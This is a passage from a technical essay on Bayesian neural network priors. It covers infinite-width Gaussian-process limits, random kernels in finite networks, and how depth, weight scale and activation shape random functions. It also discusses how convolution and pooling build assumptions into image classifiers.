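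I think this result refutes the strongest version of the conjecture, that any Gaussian weight prior gives a useless posterior. But Lee and colleagues chose the depth and the variances using held-out images, so the result doesn't show that every Gaussian prior is good. An accuracy of 55.7% on CIFAR-10 is respectable only for a fully connected network, since Zhang and colleagues' convolutional network did far better.

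### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

The infinite network's measure of similarity between inputs is fixed before any data arrive. The labels affect the network's predictions but not which inputs count as similar. They don't affect its uncertainty either, since the formula for the predictive variance contains the training inputs and the noise level but not the labels.

Ordinary networks are also supposed to learn features, meaning that during training their hidden units come to respond to properties of the input that help with the task. Matthews and colleagues recall that the physicist David MacKay remarked in 2002 that this learning is lost in the Gaussian-process limit, and that Neal had made similar comments. The loss is more worrying in the deep version of the limit, because many people regard learned layers of features as the reason deep networks work.

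Suppose there are 100 inputs and the label is the product of two of them. A kernel that depends only on the lengths of the input vectors and the angles between them gives the coefficients of all 4,950 such products independent priors with the same variance. Evidence that one product matters therefore does not reduce the prior variance of the others. The Gaussian process must in effect estimate 4,950 separate coefficients, which takes thousands of examples. A network that could adjust its hidden units might find the relevant pair and ignore the other 98 inputs.

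Hron and colleagues proved that in this limit the posterior of any particular weight, apart from the output bias, converges to its prior, so the posteriors over individual weights are uninformative. The posterior over functions is still informative, because tiny shifts in a very large number of output weights add up to change the predictions. The hidden units' weights also move too little to change the features.

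One could fit the weight and bias variances to the data, but Matthews and colleagues doubt that adjusting a few numbers can replace learning features. Avoiding the Gaussian-process limit requires breaking a condition of the central limit theorem, for example by keeping some layers narrow or using weights with infinite variance.

### Finite networks have random kernels

Real networks have finite width, and for them Lee and colleagues give an exact description. Fix the weights of all the hidden layers. The output is then a sum of fixed numbers multiplied by Gaussian weights, so it is exactly Gaussian, with kernel

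σ_b² + σ_w² × (average of h_j(x) h_j(x′) over the network's actual hidden units)

This average differs between random networks, so drawing a function from a finite network's prior amounts to drawing a random kernel and then a function from the Gaussian process with that kernel. With one hidden layer, the variance of the average is proportional to 1/H, so in the limit every network has the same kernel.

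Mixing Gaussians with different variances gives a distribution with more values near zero and more extreme values than a single Gaussian with the same overall variance. The product of two standard normal weights from the first section is an extreme case, with only one hidden unit. It falls more than four standard deviations from zero about a hundred times as often as a normal variable does.

Excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a normal distribution, shows how quickly this effect fades. For a ReLU network without biases that has L hidden layers of width H, it is 3[(1 + 5/H)ᴸ − 1]. Three layers of 50 units give about 1, and three layers of 1,000 units give 0.045. The network's outputs become more Gaussian as it gets wider and less Gaussian as it gets deeper.

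In 2021 Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derived the exact distribution of such a network's outputs at a single input, and *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) independently reached similar results. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, rewrote the formula in a form that is easy to simulate. Each ReLU unit is active with probability 1/2, so the simulation starts with a coin toss for every unit. The number of active units in each layer determines the distribution of a random variance, and the output is normal with that variance. If every unit in a layer is inactive, the output is exactly zero, which happens with probability 1/8 in a network with a single hidden layer of three units.

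The probability of an output of size r falls roughly as exp(−c r^(2/D)), where D is the number of layers of weights and c is a constant. The tail is Gaussian for D = 1 and exponential for D = 2. Coulson and Wells show that even the heavier tails of deeper networks are too light for estimating p unknown numbers from one noisy measurement of each, where the noise has variance 1. Using the measurements themselves as estimates gives an expected total squared error of p for any true values, and no method has a lower worst-case error. If the prior for the unknown numbers is the output of a random ReLU network, the Bayesian estimate's expected error exceeds p for some true values, because the prior pulls large values too strongly towards zero. Treating the output variance as unknown, with a suitable prior of its own, keeps the expected error at or below p when p is at least 5.

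This is a defect for someone who needs worst-case guarantees, but we can infer little about generalisation from it, because it concerns the size of the outputs at one input and not how the outputs at different inputs are related.

### When the data can change the kernel

Because a finite network's kernel is random, the network can also learn it from data. The training labels are more probable under some kernels than others, so the posterior puts more weight on hidden layers whose similarity measure suits the task. This is the Bayesian form of feature learning, and its extent depends on the amount of data as well as the width.

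Matthews and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on six small datasets. Their networks had three hidden layers of 50 units, and they used long sampling runs to get close to the true posterior. The finite network and its Gaussian process agreed closely on five datasets. On the sixth, which involved predicting the drag on yacht hulls from six measurements, the finite network gave clearly better predictions. They had set the noise level and the variances in both models to suit the Gaussian process, so these settings should not have favoured the network. Sampling was so slow that they used no more than 100 training points per dataset. For one dataset it took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

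Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, derive a rule for when the departure begins, based on the ratio LP/N, where L is the number of hidden layers, P the number of training examples and N the width. If the width is much larger than both the depth and the number of examples, inference uses a fixed kernel. When LP/N is small but not negligible, the network behaves, for suitable data, like a Gaussian process whose kernel has adapted to the data by an amount proportional to LP/N. The derivation is at a physicist's level of rigour and assumes activations that are nearly linear in each layer and fewer training examples than input coordinates.

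By this measure, most networks in use are far from the limit. The best ReLU network that Lee and colleagues trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images had three hidden layers of 5,000 units, so LP/N was 27. But the ratio alone doesn't determine how closely a network matches the limit. In Matthews and colleagues' experiments, LP/N was 6 for all three datasets with 100 training points, and only the yacht data showed a clear difference from the limit. Those datasets had at most six input coordinates, so they fall outside Hanin and Zlokapa's assumptions.

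Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, connect feature learning to rare draws from the prior. They call a function aligned with the target if its projection onto the target is about as large as the target itself, which is necessary for a low error. The posterior probability of alignment is at most the prior probability of alignment divided by the average likelihood of a random network. From this they show that the number of examples needed is at least proportional to

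−log(prior probability that a random network aligns with the target)

The bound in the previous section used high prior probability to guarantee low error, while this one uses low prior probability to show that learning will need many examples. This bound becomes trivial as the assumed noise goes to zero. Rubin and colleagues estimate the prior probability using approximations and heuristics, which they checked on several small architectures. They find that the random networks that align are outliers whose hidden units happen to have the structure that feature learning produces. In some of these networks, the kernel is stronger in a useful direction, and in others a few units specialise in one feature.

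A finite network also differs most from its limit in its rare draws. Take a network with one input, 1,000 hidden units and no activation function. Its output is more than four standard deviations from zero only about 5% more often than a normal variable. An output more than 30 standard deviations from zero, however, is about 10⁴⁵ times as likely as for a normal variable. A wide network can therefore look almost Gaussian in a prior predictive check and still have a very different posterior from its limit, because conditioning on a large dataset keeps only networks that were extremely rare under the prior.

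So I would trust the limit as a guide to what typical random networks compute and to inference from small datasets with wide networks. For a large dataset, it is a baseline, and the finite network may do better or worse. Adapting the kernel isn't guaranteed to help. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' fixed kernel did slightly better than fully connected networks that could learn features. But those networks were trained by gradient descent, so the comparison doesn't show how well their exact Bayesian posterior would have predicted.

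## How weight scale, depth and activation shape the functions

Specifying that the weights are Gaussian does not fully specify a prior over functions. The kernel formulas in the previous section also depend on the weight and bias variances, the depth and the activation function. Changing these can turn a prior over almost constant functions into a prior over functions close to noise, even though every weight stays Gaussian.

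### Unit variance and variance divided by width

Consider a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and no biases, and give every weight a variance of 1. If the input vector has length 1, the sum that enters each hidden unit is a standard normal variable. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which halves the mean square from 1 to 1/2. The output is the sum of 1,000 activations, each multiplied by a weight of variance 1, so its variance is 1,000 × 1/2 = 500. Each further hidden layer of the same width multiplies the variance by another 500. With three hidden layers, the output has a standard deviation of about 11,000.

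*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) divides the weight variance σ_w² by the width of the layer below, as in the previous section, so that the variance of each unit's input doesn't grow with width. σ_w² still matters in a deep network. With σ_w² = 1 instead of 2, each ReLU layer halves the variance, so it shrinks about a thousandfold over ten layers.

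In terms of the L2 penalty from the first section, a variance of 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5 and a variance of 2/1,000 to λ = 250. The second prior penalizes the weights 500 times as strongly, but someone who reports only that they used a Gaussian prior leaves this difference out.

The difference clearly matters for regression, because a standard deviation of 11,000 is far too large for a quantity that varies between −1 and 1. A classifier usually passes its outputs through the softmax function, which turns the differences between them into probabilities. A difference of 5 makes one class about 150 times as probable as another. With outputs in the thousands, nearly every random network assigns almost all the probability to one class for nearly every input. The prior of the image classifier ResNet-20 shows similar saturation.

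### Depth makes inputs look alike

The variance determines how large the outputs are, but the correlation between outputs determines how the prior generalises. For ReLU networks without biases, the recursion from the previous section gives these values for two inputs at right angles:

| Hidden ReLU layers | Correlation between the outputs | Chance that the outputs have different signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
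| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 3% |

The last column is arccos(correlation)/π, the probability that two jointly normal variables with mean zero have opposite signs. If the sign of the output determines the predicted class, a random network with 100 layers puts almost all inputs in one class.

The correlation rises because ReLU activations are never negative. Two hidden vectors with no negative entries cannot point in opposite directions, and they usually have positive entries in some of the same positions. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that for independent random inputs the expected similarity rises with every ReLU layer and tends to 1. The expected similarity stays at 0 for tanh, which squashes numbers to between −1 and 1 and treats positive and negative values symmetrically.

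A function drawn from the 100-layer prior is roughly a random constant plus a small variation across inputs. If each output has a standard deviation of 1, the outputs for two inputs at right angles typically differ by less than 0.1. Data can still reveal this variation, but it takes many examples when the label noise is about as large.

### Order and chaos in tanh networks

In a tanh network, the weight scale decides whether depth pulls inputs together or pushes them apart. Poole and colleagues follow two nearly identical inputs through a wide random network. Let c be the correlation between the sums that they produce in a layer. Each further layer multiplies the gap 1 − c by about

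χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

where φ′ is the slope of the activation, z is a standard normal variable and q* is the variance at which the sums settle after a few layers. If χ₁ is below 1, nearby inputs converge, and Poole and colleagues call the network ordered. If χ₁ is above 1, nearby inputs separate and the network is chaotic.

The biases are the same for every input, so they make the network's representations of different inputs more alike, while large weights and the nonlinearity of tanh make them less alike. For a fixed bias variance, raising the weight scale σ_w moves the network from order to chaos. Without biases, this transition occurs at σ_w = 1.

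The effect is clearest when the weights are very large. Each tanh unit then outputs nearly −1 or 1, and without biases one layer changes a correlation of c between two inputs to (2/π) arcsin c. For inputs 8 degrees apart, the correlation starts at 0.99, falls to 0.91, 0.73, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.23 over the first five layers, and is 0.02 after ten.

Ordered and chaotic networks both give bad priors if they are deep enough. In the limit of infinite depth, every pair of different inputs has the same correlation. For an ordered network with biases this correlation is 1, so the prior contains only constant functions. For a chaotic network it is below 1, and an input's label is no more informative about nearby inputs than about very different ones. The chaotic network can then learn nothing except the average label, so its prior is about as useless as the uniform prior in the no-free-lunch theorems.

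Poole and colleagues present chaos as a strength of deep networks. When they sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks with large weights, it became a tangled curve whose total curvature grew exponentially with depth but not with width. They also prove that no shallow network can compute such functions efficiently. These results show what deep networks can represent, but a function this tangled is usually a poor description of what someone expects before seeing data.

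How deep a network can usefully be depends on χ₁. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) show in *Deep Information Propagation* that the correlation approaches its limit like e^(−l/ξ) with depth l. In the ordered regime, ξ = −1/ln χ₁, which is about 9 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ₁ = 0.99. ξ is infinite at χ₁ = 1, the "edge of chaos". They trained fully connected networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and training worked only when the depth was not much larger than ξ.

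That experiment is about gradient descent, which fails because the gradients vanish in ordered networks and explode in chaotic ones. The same χ₁ controls both the gradients and the prior, so people who pick a weight scale that lets a deep tanh network train also avoid the two degenerate priors, even if they have no beliefs about functions.

Even at the critical scale, σ_w = 1, the signal shrinks with depth because tanh(u) is always closer to zero than u. After 100 layers its variance is only about 0.005. Hanin and Zlokapa note that a fixed tanh therefore gives a degenerate prior as the depth goes to infinity. They use an activation that becomes closer to linear as the network gets deeper, φ(t) = t + ψt³/(3L) for L layers, and keep the weight variance within order 1/L of the critical value. So the activation and the weight variance must both change with depth to keep the function prior from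 degenerating.

### Functions of functions

Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks*, found a related problem in deep Gaussian processes, which apply a series of functions, each drawn from a Gaussian process. These models resemble neural networks in which very wide layers alternate with narrow ones.

When each function has one input and one output, the slope of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its layers. Even if we choose the kernel so that the average size of the slope stays at 1, the typical slope shrinks with depth, because a product of random slopes is usually small and occasionally huge. The geometric mean of the slope's size falls by a third with each layer and is below 0.02 after ten. Functions drawn from the prior are therefore almost flat nearly everywhere, with rare, very steep jumps.

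When each layer has several values, a deep chain responds at any point to input changes in only one direction. This prior suits few tasks, since most decisions depend on more than one property of the input. Duvenaud and colleagues used an idea from Neal, connecting the original input to every layer, which removes the problem even with 50 layers.

However, the problem did not appear for hundreds of layers when each function in the chain had more than 100 outputs, so it is unlikely to matter much for wide networks of moderate depth.

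### Why ReLU networks react differently

Unlike tanh, ReLU satisfies ReLU(au) = a ReLU(u) for any positive number a. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights in one layer by a therefore multiplies the output by a. The sign of the output and the class with the largest output stay the same.

The prior over labellings, P(f), is therefore the same for every weight scale. The network whose outputs had a standard deviation of 11,000 has the same P(f) as one with σ_w² = 2. The weight scale still affects Bayesian inference if the likelihood uses softmax probabilities, because a confident wrong prediction then lowers the likelihood far more than an uncertain one.

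ReLU networks without biases never become chaotic. For nearly identical inputs, the function that maps their correlation at one layer to their correlation at the next has a slope of exactly 1 at any weight scale, so these networks are always at the edge of chaos. Correlations still drift towards 1, but slowly, with the gap shrinking roughly as the inverse square of the depth. In an ordered tanh network, the gap shrinks exponentially.

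The effect of biases depends on their size relative to the weights. Holmes (2023) studies networks with one input and one hidden ReLU layer in *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*. Their functions consist of straight segments, with a possible kink at −b/w for each hidden unit with weight w and bias b. If w and b have the same Gaussian distribution, a network with 1,000 hidden units has on average 500 kinks between −1 and 1, whatever the variance.

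When Holmes also drew the biases from an interval [−T, T] and the vector of 1,000 weights from a ball of radius T, the expected number of kinks fell to about 25. He attributes such differences to the shape of the weight distribution. Here, the number fell because each weight in a ball with so many dimensions is typically about T/√1,000, far smaller than a typical bias, which puts most kinks far outside the input interval. The number of kinks is also a doubtful measure of complexity, because a curve with 500 tiny bends can look smooth.

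### Measuring the complexity of random networks

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared many kinds of networks by looking directly at the functions they compute with random weights. They gave each network two inputs between −1 and 1 and evaluated it on a grid of 64 by 64 points, which yields a small greyscale picture of the function. They then measured its complexity in three ways:

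- the average frequency of the waves that add up to the picture, weighted by the size of each wave
- the average order of the polynomials that add up to it, weighted in the same way
- the size of the dictionary that a Lempel-Ziv compression program builds when it compresses the list of outputs.

The three measures agreed closely. Teney and colleagues drew the weights from uniform distributions, but Gaussian weights gave similar results.

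| Feature of the network | Complexity of the random functions |
| --- | --- |
| ReLU | low at every depth and weight scale they tried |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (relatives of ReLU) | low, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
| tanh, sine and bell-shaped activations | rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| more units per layer | no effect |
| layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's values to mean 0 and variance 1) | no longer depends on weight scale |
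| residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | very low at any depth |
| multiplying hidden values by one another | higher |

Much of this fits the theory above. Complexity grows with weight scale for tanh because large weights make the network chaotic. In a ReLU network without biases, changing the weight scale only multiplies the function by a constant, which leaves all three measures unchanged. The networks in the experiment had biases, but their results still matched this prediction well.

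Virtually all ReLU networks with random weights computed simple functions. They can represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights. To show this, Teney and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a photograph and then shuffled the weights within each layer. The ReLU networks went back to simple functions, whereas networks with tanh and similar activations kept some of their complexity, because part of it came from the size of the weights, which shuffling doesn't change. A Gaussian prior that is too broad is therefore a much bigger problem for tanh networks than for ReLU networks.

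A preference for simple functions depends on the network's design. Teney and colleagues built a network without this preference. Its weights were the sizes and phases of waves, with all frequencies equally likely. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could fit it to the training data perfectly, but its predictions elsewhere were essentially random.

### Does the best prior match the target's complexity?

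Teney and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion from these results that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, visible with random weights, and that a network generalises when this level matches the complexity of the function it must learn. In their formal version, training turns a preferred complexity c into g(c), where g is an unknown increasing function. Of two architectures, the one whose g(c) is closer to the complexity of the target function generalises better.

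Teney and colleagues tested this with a task in which the label depends on the remainder when a sum of integers is divided by M. They used M = 10, 7 and 4, and the label changes faster as the sum grows when M is smaller. ReLU networks learned only the M = 10 version. They could fit the training data for the others perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations learned all three, provided the researchers multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger when the labels changed faster, as the theory predicts.

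In a second test, the networks had to read handwritten digits next to a grey band whose shade almost perfectly indicated the answer. Networks biased toward very simple functions relied on the shade. Those with a moderate bias toward complexity were best at reading the digits, and a stronger bias toward complexity made them worse.

These experiments support a weaker claim than the formal one. Some activations failed on the remainder task at every constant that Teney and colleagues tried, so matching the complexity is not enough, as they acknowledge. Two functions can be equally complex but otherwise unrelated. Because g is unknown, the theory also cannot be used to choose the best architecture before training. The networks in these tests learned by gradient descent, so the results apply to the Bayesian posterior only to the extent that it shares gradient descent's bias.

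In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for ordinary tasks on which a preference for simplicity hurts. They learned new activations instead of comparing known ones. Each activation was a curve made of about 50 straight pieces. An inner loop repeatedly trained fresh networks with the activation, and an outer loop adjusted its shape to improve their accuracy on held-out examples.

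On standard image classification, the new activations hardly helped. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, which is already widely used. But when the networks had to predict the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a 7, the learned activations gave clearly better results, and the more complex functions were more accurate. The pictures and the right answers were the same in both cases, so whether a prior suits a problem depends partly on how one encodes the answer.

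They also found gains on other kinds of data. On 16 tabular datasets, where neural networks often do worse than decision trees, learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity differed between datasets, and for some it was low. On 22 arithmetic tasks, a single activation learned from all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

The same tuning achieved almost nothing on image classification, so the general benefit of tuning a design on its task cannot explain the gains elsewhere. A more likely explanation is that researchers settled on ReLU and its relatives largely through work on images, and that the resulting prior suits images better than tables or arithmetic.

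### Transformers with random weights

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, process a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their attention layers update each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens in the sequence. The layers between the attention layers are ordinary ones like those discussed above.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues had untrained GPT-2 language models generate 100 tokens each, always picking the most probable next token. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the standard activation with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex, as in the small networks.

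Li and colleagues found a more extreme skew in the predictions of untrained networks. They fed the networks sequences of random tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. If all tokens were equally likely to be predicted, each would be the top prediction for about 0.002% of sequences. In a version of GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights, one token was the top prediction for 10.2% of the sequences of length 1,024. With different random weights, a different token was predicted most often. Li and colleagues describe the effect as robust across architectures, but its size varies widely. In a small version of LLaMA-2, no token was the top prediction for more than 0.09% of sequences.

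The cause is the same drift towards similarity as in ReLU networks. GPT-2's standard activation is also asymmetric, so the feedforward layers make the vectors for different sequences more alike. Attention layers had no such effect on their own, but they strengthen it when combined with feedforward layers, because averaging many vectors reduces their differences and keeps what they share. In a simplified model, one ReLU layer gives different vectors a similarity of 1/π, and averaging over T tokens then raises it to T/(T + π − 1), or 0.98 for 128 tokens.

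A Gaussian prior on the weights favours functions whose output depends rather little on the input. It does not favour any particular token. Each random network produces some token more than others, but that token varies between networks, so the differences even out over many draws.

Attention also has regimes similar to order and chaos. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, analysed long sequences and found a critical size for the scores that determine how much each token attends to the others. Below it, every token attends to all the others about equally, so all the vectors become alike unless strong residual connections preserve their differences. Above it, each token attends to only a few others, and the random weights determine which ones, regardless of meaning. They trained 60-layer transformers that started with either problem,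 and none learned. Networks with small initial weights and strong residual connections trained well.

For a sequence of 1,024 tokens whose vectors are normalised and initially unrelated, the critical standard deviation of the attention scores is about 3.7. If every weight has variance 1 and the vectors have 512 entries, the scores have a standard deviation of 512. An isotropic Gaussian prior with unit variance therefore puts the transformer far above the critical value, unless the network itself scales the weights down. The small random weights normally used to start training put it below that value.

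## How connectivity builds in assumptions about the data

A network's connectivity determines which units feed into which others and which connections share a weight. Changing the connectivity can greatly change the prior over functions, even if every weight keeps the same Gaussian distribution.

### Full connection and convolution

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A fully connected layer that turns these into another 3,072 numbers needs about 9.4 million weights, one for each pair of input and output.

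In a convolutional layer, each output depends on a small window of the picture, here 3 by 3 pixels in each of three colours. The layer applies the same 27 weights, called a filter, at every position. The outputs of one filter form a grid called a channel. This layer has three channels, so it needs only 81 weights.

In one dimension, a filter with weights w_β produces the output z(t) = Σ_β w_β x(t + β) at position t. If we shift the image by s pixels, so that x′(t) = x(t − s), the output becomes

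z′(t) = Σ_β w_β x(t − s + β) = z(t − s)

Shifting the image therefore shifts the response, whatever the weights are, though this fails at the edges unless the image wraps around. The activation acts on each value separately, so the property holds for any number of convolutional layers. Many networks then average each channel over all positions (a form of pooling), after which shifting the image doesn't change the output.

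Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that a wide enough fully connected network can simulate any convolutional one. To do so, it needs zero weights outside each unit's window and the same set of weights in every window. Under a Gaussian prior, weights that even roughly fit this pattern are extremely rare. So a fully connected network can represent functions that treat shifted images alike, but this prior makes them very improbable.

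### Scrambled pixels

The kernel of a very wide fully connected network stays the same if we rearrange the pixels of every image in the same way. The whole function prior also has this symmetry, at any width.

The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so the network computes f(x) = g(Wx), where g is the rest of the network. If we first rotate or reflect the input by multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix R, the network computes g(WRx). Each row of W is a vector of independent normal weights with equal variance, whose distribution is the same in every direction. WR therefore has the same distribution as W, and the function x ↦ f(Rx) is exactly as probable as f.

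Rearranging the pixels is one such transformation. It only reorders the columns of W, so the weights don't have to be Gaussian, just independent and identically distributed.

The CIFAR-10 labels therefore have the same marginal likelihood whether the photographs are intact or all have their pixels scrambled in the same way, and the posterior makes the same predictions. In this sense, the prior gives natural images no advantage over scrambled ones. The infinite fully connected network that reached 55.7% on CIFAR-10 would have scored the same on the scrambled photographs, which look like noise to a person.

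Li, Zhang and Arora show how this symmetry can cause errors. In their simplest task, each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1. The label is the sign of that number. Suppose the fifth number was zero in every training example. Flipping its sign is a reflection that leaves the training data unchanged, but it turns a test input with a 1 in fifth place into one with a −1 there. The posterior must therefore give the same prediction for both, although their labels differ. After d/2 training examples, at least half of the places have only ever contained zeros, so the error rate is at least 25%.

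A convolutional network with a one-pixel filter that adds up its outputs computes w(x₁ + … + x_d). A single example reveals the sign of w, and every later prediction is right. (The same network would be useless if the label depended on which place was filled.)

In a second task, the inputs are d random normal numbers, and the label depends on whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. Li, Zhang and Arora prove that any learner with the rotation symmetry needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², while convolutional networks can learn the task from a number that doesn't grow with d. Their paper is about gradient descent, but the bound also applies to the exact Bayesian posterior, which has the same symmetry, so better posterior sampling cannot remove this disadvantage.

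### One bright pixel

Convolutional networks combine local windows, shared weights and often pooling. A locally connected network helps separate their effects because it has the same windows as a convolutional network but separate weights at each position.

Each image in this example is a long row of pixels, all dark except one. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, no biases and windows three pixels wide. The table shows how strongly the prior correlates the network's outputs for two such images, depending on how far apart the bright pixels are.

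| Distance between the bright pixels | Fully connected | Locally connected | Convolution without pooling | Convolution with pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 pixel | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 2 pixels | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fully connected prior does not depend on the distance between positions. Local windows make nearby positions more closely related than distant ones under the prior, and pooling over shared filters makes all positions equivalent.

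Sharing weights without pooling makes no difference here. Without pooling, the output is a sum over channels and positions, with an independent output weight for each channel at each position. When we multiply the outputs for two images and average over the weights, only terms from the same position remain, and a locally connected network has those too.

Weight sharing still has an effect, but correlations don't capture it. Once we fix the filters, the convolutional network's outputs for two distant bright pixels are independent normal variables with the same variance, which depends on the filters. We can therefore use one output to better predict the size of the other, but not its sign. As the number of channels grows, this variance approaches the same value for every random network, so the effect disappears.

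### Infinitely many channels

Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) proved in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* that deep convolutional networks approach a Gaussian process as the number of channels grows. Without pooling, locally connected networks approach the same Gaussian process. Shifting an image shifts the hidden layers' responses in every random convolutional network, but without pooling this doesn't affect the limiting posterior's predictions.

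They compared the limits with networks trained by gradient descent. These are the best test accuracies on CIFAR-10, for trained networks that fit every training label:

| Connectivity | Infinite Bayesian network | Trained finite network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 58.9% | 54.5% |
| Convolution without pooling | 67.1% | 66.7% with small training steps, 75.2% with large ones |
| Convolution with pooling | 77.4% | 85.2% |

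The infinite networks give the cleanest evidence that connectivity matters, because they all have independent Gaussian weights and their inference is exact. Local windows add about 8 percentage points, and pooling adds about 10 more. The pooling figure is less certain, because the calculation takes so much compute that Novak and colleagues evaluated only one infinite network with pooling.

Without pooling, the best trained convolutional network beat its infinite counterpart by 8 points. Fully connected and locally connected networks showed no such advantage, so Novak and colleagues conjecture that weight sharing helps finite networks. This is plausible because a finite network can learn a filter that is useful in one part of the image and apply it everywhere, whereas an infinite network cannot adapt its filters. But Novak and colleagues did not run Bayesian inference on finite networks, so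 the advantage could come from the finite network's prior, from gradient descent or from both.

The cancellation also depends on the weights being independent. According to *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk showed in 2021 that a prior with correlations between the weights at different positions preserves the benefit of sharing in the limit and improves performance. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* also found strong correlations between weights within the filters of a trained ResNet-20, but none between channels. An isotropic prior leaves out the correlations within filters.

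### The deep image prior

Wilson and Izmailov cite two earlier experiments as strong evidence that broad Gaussian priors on weights give useful priors over functions. One comes from *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017). Wilson and Izmailov describe it as showing that randomly initialised convolutional networks restore damaged images "without training".

Ulyanov and colleagues restore a damaged photograph using a convolutional network that turns a fixed array of random noise into an image. They adjust the network's two million weights by gradient descent until its output resembles the photograph, stopping before it reproduces the damage. The network is fitted to no other image, so it is not trained in the usual sense, but the restored picture comes from fitted weights, not random ones.

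The method works well. On nine noisy colour photographs, it scored 29.2 decibels on a standard measure of image quality after 1,800 steps. Averaging outputs over late steps and two runs raised the score to 31.0. CBM3D, a leading hand-designed method, scored 31.4.

Training must stop early because, given enough steps, the network can fit almost any image, including pure noise. But it fits natural photographs much faster than noise or scrambled photographs. In one example, the network had removed most of the compression damage from a picture after 2,400 steps, but had reproduced it after 50,000. *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019) found that the network learns an image's coarse, low-frequency content first, so stopping early filters out fine detail. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) shows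 that a network with fixed filters also fits photographs faster than noise.

The original experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the architecture and gradient descent. The preference for natural images might come from the function prior or from the path that gradient descent takes.

Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) tested the prior more directly in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*. They added random noise to each gradient step so that the weights approximately sampled the posterior, then averaged the resulting images. This removed the need for early stopping. On their test photograph, the average was better than the result of ordinary gradient descent at its best step. Adding an L2 penalty without the noise, which gives the peak of the posterior, did not prevent overfitting. So the prior seems to favour photographs over noise, and the benefit appears when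 one averages over the posterior.

Cheng and colleagues also showed that, with many channels, such a network's random images approach a Gaussian process in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position. If the input is pure noise and the network has only convolutional layers, every pair of pixels has the same correlation, so neighbouring pixels are no more correlated than distant ones. The networks for image restoration also shrink and enlarge the image between layers, and they found that enlarging creates correlations over longer distances.

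This is a prior over images, however. It tells us little about a classifier, whose prior is over ways of assigning labels to images.

### Random filters and random outputs

The other experiment that Wilson and Izmailov cite comes from the random-label paper by Zhang and colleagues. A simple Gaussian kernel that compared CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel reached 54% accuracy. Applying the same kernel to the outputs of an untrained convolutional network with 32,000 random filters raised the accuracy considerably.

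Zhang and colleagues report that the test error fell from 46% to 17%, which means an accuracy of 83%. This is more impressive than the 71% given by Wilson and Izmailov, who may have read the result as a fall of 17 points. An L2 penalty raised the accuracy from 83% to 85%.

The filters in this experiment stay random, but the classifier on top of them learns from all the training labels. This is close to a test of the function prior, because the average product of two images' hidden activations determines the kernel of a network with random hidden layers. Still, Zhang and colleagues don't state the distribution of the filters, and they didn't compare them with random features from a fully connected network, so the gain could partly come from having many nonlinear features of any kind. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) does specify the distribution,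 and reports that fixed filters with independent standard normal weights also supported good CIFAR-10 classifiers, not far behind learned filters.

Wilson and Izmailov measured LeNet-5's function prior directly, using only random draws of the weights and runs of the network. With a weight standard deviation of 1, the average correlation between outputs was 0.84 to 0.89 for two images of the same digit and 0.71 to 0.81 for images of different digits. It was 0.85 for two 7s and 0.80 for a 7 and a 2, so a single example hardly separates these digits, though many together might.

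The test also doesn't show that convolution causes the stronger correlation between images of the same digit. These images share more pixels than images of different digits do, so even a linear model with a Gaussian prior would usually correlate them more strongly. Repeating the test with a fully connected network, or with scrambled digits, would show how much the connectivity adds.

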